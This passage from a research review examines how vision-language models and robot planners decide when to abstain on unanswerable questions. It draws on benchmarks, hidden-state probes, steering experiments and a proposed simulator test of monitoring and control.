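They attribute this to the reward used in training. Reasoning models learn from problems whose answers a program can check, and such training seldom rewards a model for saying that a problem can't be solved. They found supporting evidence in Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Recall mostly rose during the first two stages, in which the model learned from example responses and from preferences between responses. It fell in the third, which rewarded checkable answers. Rewarding checkable answers gives models the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe for benchmarks.

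It is less clear how much of the 24% drop is a loss of discrimination. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was generally high, and they report that F1 shows the same trend. But recall and F1 would both fall if reasoning training only made models more reluctant to abstain. Qwen3-VL-32B's F1 drops from 46.11% to 35.10% with thinking, but its *d′* does not drop. The incentive explanation would also predict a shift of criterion, because a reward that never favours abstaining discourages abstention on all questions.

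The models' reasoning contains more expressions of doubt than their final answers do. When the judge also read the reasoning, it found more abstentions, but its precision fell, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself. Counting every expression of doubt as an abstention would therefore produce many false positives.

For robot plans, Yeke and colleagues varied the reasoning level of GPT-5.4 Mini.

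| Reasoning level | Missing capability | Missing referent | Underspecified intent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 12.7% | 17.7% | 14.2% |
| Low | 40.9% | 9.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |
| Medium | 30.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 11.6% |
| High | 24.7% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 9.8% |

They conclude that reasoning reduces abstention, perhaps because it helps the planner construct workarounds. That fits most of the table, but a little reasoning sharply increased abstention on instructions that require a sense the planner lacks. A little reasoning may be enough for the planner to recognize that it can't smell an orange, while more may let it find a workaround. The test has no feasible instructions, so we can't tell whether the high reasoning setting also made the planner less likely to decline those.

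### Larger models

Wu and colleagues summarise the effect of scale as marginal. That seems right for recall, which rises only from 23.59% at 2B to 31.30% at 32B in Qwen3-VL's Instruct models, with the 8B model scoring higher than the 32B. But scale has a larger and more consistent effect on *d′* than prompting or thinking does. *d′* rises with every step in size, from 0.46 to 1.21 for the Instruct models and from 0.71 to 1.28 for the Thinking models, because the larger models make far fewer false abstentions, which recall doesn't measure. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's *d′* even more, from about 0.8 to 2.2 (the author's arithmetic), but text-only systems did nearly as well, so that gain isn't evidence of better judgment about the scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest *d′* among the models without such training, at about 1.6, but Google hasn't published its size.

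The values for the largest Qwen models are the least certain. The 32B Thinking model's false abstention rate of 2.0% is lower than the rate at which the judge mislabeled answers as abstentions in its validation test. If the judge mislabeled just 1% of this model's answers, the true false abstention rate would be about 1% and *d′* about 1.5. The larger models may also make fewer false abstentions partly because they see better, and not only because they are better at judging when to abstain. For example, a model that can make out the logo on a monitor has no reason to decline a question about its brand.

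Two other comparisons found almost no effect of scale, but both rely on recall. Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found nearly the same average abstention. On RoboAbstention, GPT-5.4 abstained on 12.9% of instructions, Mini on 14.2% and Nano on 12.5%. But Mini declined three times as many missing-capability instructions as the full model, and Nano declined far fewer subjective ones than either. Qwen3-VL's recall understated the improvement in its *d′*, so flat recall across model sizes is weak evidence that larger models are no better at telling when to abstain.

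## What the scores show about a model's self-knowledge

When a robot says that a bathroom floor it hasn't seen is dry, an abstention test records the error but not its cause. The robot may lack metacognition, meaning that it doesn't monitor what it knows or doesn't act on that monitoring. But a robot that monitors its knowledge well would make the same error if it thought its prompt required it to always answer. A missed abstention has at least four possible explanations.

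| Explanation | In the bathroom case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't perceive the gap | It took the laundry room for the bathroom | It also fails direct questions about what it has seen |
| The model registered the gap but didn't use it | Its internal states depend on whether the recording shows the bathroom, but its reply doesn't | It answers even when the prompt allows it to decline |
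| The model took the task to demand an answer | The prompt asked for a final answer | Permission to decline raises recall with few extra false abstentions |
| The model understood the request differently from the annotators | It took the user to want a likely guess | People who read the same request disagree with the label |

Only the first two explanations suggest a problem with perception, monitoring or control. The explanation may also differ between questions in the same test, so a low score may have more than one cause.

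### What happens when the model may decline

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an abstention recall of only 1.04% on AbstainEQA. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested the same model on exam-style questions with images, about half of them altered to be unanswerable. It declined 1.2% of the unanswerable questions when the prompt allowed it to abstain, and 41.7% when the prompt stated consequences for wrong answers. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only one point, and the published rates imply that it wrongly declined at most about 5% of them. Claude could therefore recognize many of the unanswerable questions that it tried to answer under the first prompt.

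*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) is a larger comparison of 16 VLMs on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. Each pair has an answerable case and an abstention case that differ in one respect. In half of the pairs, the video differs. In the abstention case, for example, a wall hides the outcome or the video stops before a seesaw tips. In the other half, the question differs, and the abstention case asks, for example, about a ball of a colour that isn't in the scene.

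The standard prompt tells the model that it is part of a robot and asks for a final answer. The guided prompt also tells it to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. The table shows average results and the *d′* values calculated from them.

| Model | Recall, standard | Recall, guided | False abstention rate, standard | False abstention rate, guided | *d′*, standard | *d′*, guided |
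|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35% | 46% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 0.9 | 1.0 |

False abstentions rose for all five models, but only slightly for Gemini and GPT-5. Many of those two models' missed abstentions could have occurred because the task seemed to require an answer. That explains much less for Qwen3-VL-8B, which under both prompts declined to answer for 10.9% of the videos with a hidden outcome.

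The added sentence also reminds the model to check the evidence, so a model that improves may have detected the gap in the evidence all along, or only after the reminder. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* reports a related weakness in tests of unusual and ambiguous images. Newer and larger VLMs did better, but they still often hallucinated because they tended to follow instructions strictly.

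### Reading answerability from internal states

Researchers can check whether a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input, reflect that information is missing. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a question is answerable.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, built a set of 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. After they removed questions whose wording gave away the label, a text-only probe was right 48% of the time, about chance. They then tested 11 VLMs in two ways, asking the question itself or asking only whether the image contains enough evidence to answer it.

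| Models | Recall when answering | Recall when judging | False abstention rate when answering | False abstention rate when judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 2.0% | 31.6% |

The models might have worked out whether a question was answerable only because the judging prompt asked them to. To check, He and Chen took the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B while it was judging and found the direction that best separated the average answerable question from the average unanswerable one. They then measured how far its hidden states lay along the same direction when the prompt asked only for an answer. This measure separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the states from judging, so the information was there even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

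The internal signal may not indicate missing evidence in general, though. He and Chen trained a system called Rep2Act to turn this signal into an explicit decision before each reply. Its AUROC was 0.93 on their own test but only 0.57 and 0.58 on two other image benchmarks, little better than chance. Part of the signal probably reflects features of their photographs or of the model that wrote their questions.

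Pramono and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training a probe on one type of gap and testing it on another. Across 12 such tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 and averaged 0.79. These figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from whichever of the model's 37 layers did best on the test data. But the 0.91 is hard to dismiss, because that probe trained on videos with a wall and each of its test pairs used the same video with different questions, so it couldn't succeed by detecting walls.

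They also checked whether the probe was only detecting that the model was about to abstain. They repeated the tests using only cases where the model should have abstained but answered, matched with their answerable versions, and the average results hardly changed.

The signal was much weaker for some gaps than for others. A simpler classifier caught 89% of the cases where an object disappeared behind a wall, 34% of those where an object had not yet come out of a tunnel, and 7% of those where the video stopped while dice were tumbling. In the dice cases, the model may well not have detected the gap at all.

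Among the unwarranted answers from "thinking" models, 17% to 24% followed reasoning text that expressed doubt, which is consistent with the model detecting that information was missing but answering anyway. The reasoning before the other unwarranted answers expressed no doubt.

### Why a probe doesn't show use

A probe can find information in a model's hidden state that has no influence on the model's reply. The researchers also train the probe on labels, so the probe may supply the connection between "there is a wall" and "this can't be answered", while the model itself may represent only the wall.

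In one of He and Chen's experiments, changing a model's internal answerability score had little effect on its decisions to answer or abstain. They trained the model so that the probe's score when it was answering moved closer to the score when it was judging. The share of correct decisions rose only from 76.7% to 77.3%.

Researchers can test whether a model's hidden state affects its reply by changing that state and observing the result, a method called *steering*. Pramono and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for answerable cases from the average for abstention cases to get a direction. Under the guided prompt, adding this direction while Qwen3-VL-8B processed answerable cases raised its false abstention rate from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it while the model processed abstention cases lowered its recall from 67% to 32%.

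Steering made the model worse on both kinds of case, as the researchers intended. They were testing whether this direction can control abstention, and the result does not show that steering improves discrimination. Under the standard prompt, the same steering raised false abstentions only from 0% to 1% in Qwen, but from 3% to 17% in Gemma and from 13% to 50% in LLaVA. Pramono and colleagues conclude that Qwen's standard prompt blocks the signal from reaching its output.

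The effect depended on the direction of the push as well as its strength. Pushing the model in a direction taken from questions about unobservable details raised false abstentions on answerable videos from 0% to 48%. On the same videos, an equally strong push in a direction taken from videos that stopped too soon raised them to 2%.

Strong steering can produce an abstention by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Subtracting the direction gives better evidence that the model normally uses it, because this removed abstentions that the model would otherwise have made, although it might also just make the model more likely to answer in general. The steering results also may not describe the model that the benchmark scored. Before any steering, Qwen abstained on 76% of 50 videos that stopped too soon, under the guided prompt, compared with 7.8% of such videos in the main benchmark. The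 choice of videos or the software settings must have made a large difference.

### Steering for better decisions

Hasanov and colleagues tried to improve the model LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B by steering it. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used it to find features that were more active when the model correctly chose "unanswerable" than when it correctly answered. They then strengthened three of these abstention features and suppressed three features associated with answering. The steering was stronger when the abstention features were already active.

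The table gives results on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice image questions with an "unanswerable" option.

| Method | Right answers to answerable questions | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Fixed bonus for choosing "unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Feature steering lowered accuracy on answerable questions by six points. Some of that loss is probably false abstention, but the score doesn't separate those cases from wrong answers. The fixed bonus is a useful control because it makes the model more likely to abstain regardless of the question. It lowered accuracy by about the same amount but raised correct abstentions by seven points less, so feature steering did more than shift the model's threshold for abstaining.

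Feature steering didn't beat the fixed bonus on every kind of gap. On MM-UPD, when the question didn't fit the image, steering raised dual accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6%, while the bonus lowered it to 39.6%. When the only problem was that the right option was missing, the bonus did better (37.5% against 30.2%). The features seem to detect a mismatch between question and image rather than uncertainty in general. Pramono and colleagues likewise found that their direction for videos that stop too soon was almost unrelated to the directions for other gaps. Neither result suggests that VLMs have a single internal signal for "I can't tell".

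### When annotators are the problem

The labels can be wrong. Of 4,066 questions that one model had labeled unanswerable for He and Chen, a second model accepted only 926. An earlier step may have made this worse by keeping the questions whose labels were hardest to predict with a text-only probe, which would include mislabeled ones. A manual check of 100 examples from the finished test set found 93% accurate. Even if all seven errors were answerable questions labeled unanswerable, they would make up about 14% of the half labeled unanswerable. When answering, the models missed more than 80% of that half, so wrong labels can't explain most of the failures.

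However, a correct label doesn't show how a model understood the request. On questions of taste, for example, the user may want an opinion. To test this, an evaluator would ask several people how they understood the request and whether the model's answer would satisfy them.

### From a fixed view to a moving agent

He and Chen used single images, as did Hasanov and colleagues, while Pramono and colleagues used short simulated videos. In many of these cases the gap is visible, such as when a wall hides a ball. But if a robot never entered a bathroom, no single frame shows that gap, so the robot has to compare the question with everything it has recorded. The closest case in TRAPSBench is the video that stops too soon, for which the internal signal was weak and specific to that type of gap.

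Long recordings also make the labels less reliable. *VirtueBench* points out that tests mark an honest refusal as wrong even when the sampled frames leave out the evidence. A probe trained on labels for the whole recording would learn the same errors.

The gap can also close while the robot moves. A robot asked "Is the floor wet?" at the front door should search first and answer once it can see the bathroom floor, so a useful signal has to change during the episode. The robot must also choose where to look. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* found that some VLMs were close to chance at identifying which additional view would provide reliable evidence for a spatial question. A robot using such a model might recognize that it lacks evidence but still drive to the wrong room.

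### Does a good score show metacognition?

Yona and colleagues argue that developers should make metacognition a goal. They divide it into introspection and regulation, which correspond to monitoring and control. They propose honest doubt as a third option for the model, which would hedge whenever it would probably contradict its answer if asked again. They consider this achievable even for a model that can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it depends only on the model's internal state.

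They add that search tools make this ability more important, because an agent needs it to decide when to search and how far to trust what it finds. A test that grades only final answers can miss poor judgment about when to search, since a good search tool can make up for it.

Honesty about internal uncertainty isn't enough for a robot, because a user who relies on a wrong answer may still slip. A robot that mistakes the laundry room for the bathroom every time would repeat the same answer with the same confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to fix them.

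The opposing view is that abstention scores support only claims about behavior. The word-count classifier that did well on AbstainEQA is good evidence for this view, since nobody would credit it with self-knowledge. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a rule such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Claude's response to a change of prompt shows that a low score is inconclusive too.

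In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) encounter the same problem with text models. They use AbstentionBench to measure metacognition but warn that training a model to refuse can teach it surface patterns. They instead train a model to judge which of two pieces of reasoning is more trustworthy. At 14 billion parameters, this method raised abstention F1 by 5.6 points over standard training. Memorised refusals are less likely to explain this gain, but abstaining more readily could also raise F1.

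The main test uses the prompt that doesn't mention abstention, so as not to reward a model for merely following an instruction. But under that prompt, a model may answer only because the task seems to require an answer. Results under both prompts are more informative than results under either alone.

The behavioral view is right about any single score, but behavior can still be evidence of metacognition. Psychologists study metacognition in people partly by measuring how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. If a robot's decisions change with the evidence while the wording of the question stays the same, a rule about words can't explain them. A care home has little reason to care why its robot declines, as long as it declines at the right times, but the cause matters to a developer because better vision won't help a robot that ignores what it has registered.

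### An experiment for monitoring and control

A simulator can save an episode and restart it from the same moment, which lets an evaluator test monitoring and control separately. Suppose a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The evaluator saves copies of the episode from before the robot reaches the bathroom and from after it has seen the floor. The bathroom door is open in half of the early copies, where the robot should go and look, and locked in the other half, where it should decline. In the late copies, the robot should answer.

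Each test starts from a fresh copy, so that one question can't influence the next:

- *Perception*: ask whether any view so far shows the bathroom floor.
- *Monitoring*: ask whether the views so far settle the user's question, without asking for the answer.
- *Ordinary use*: give the user's question and let the robot act, once with a plain prompt and once with a sentence that permits it to decline.
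- *Control*: give the user's question with a correct message about whether the views so far settle it.

The evaluator repeats this with many questions and homes. The invented results below are for three robots that all pass the perception test and are allowed to decline. The correct answer to half of the monitoring questions is "yes", so a robot that guesses would score 50%.

| Robot | Judges its evidence correctly | Acts correctly on its own | Acts correctly with the message | Likely problem |
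|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 40% | 90% | Monitoring |
| B | 90% | 40% | 90% | It doesn't apply its own judgment |
| C | 90% | 40% | 45% | It can't turn even correct information into the right action |

If a robot does badly with the plain prompt but well when told it may decline, it probably treated an answer as required. If it fails the perception test, the developer should improve its vision or memory first. Several people should also watch each saved recording and judge whether it shows enough to answer the question, since the labels depend on that judgment.

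Two more checks would help interpret the results. First, the evaluator should make the message false in some runs. If a robot has seen the wet floor but reports that it can't tell because the message said so, it is following the message rather than weighing its evidence. Second, the evaluator should give the same recordings to a different model and ask it to predict when the robot will answer wrongly. If that model predicts the errors as well as the robot's own judgments do, those judgments may reflect general skill at assessing recordings, with no special access to the robot's own state.

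With an open model, researchers could go further by removing, during ordinary use, the internal signal that a probe detects. If the robot then answered from the hallway instead of going to look, but still answered correctly once it had seen the floor, that would be good evidence that it normally uses the signal to decide when to search.
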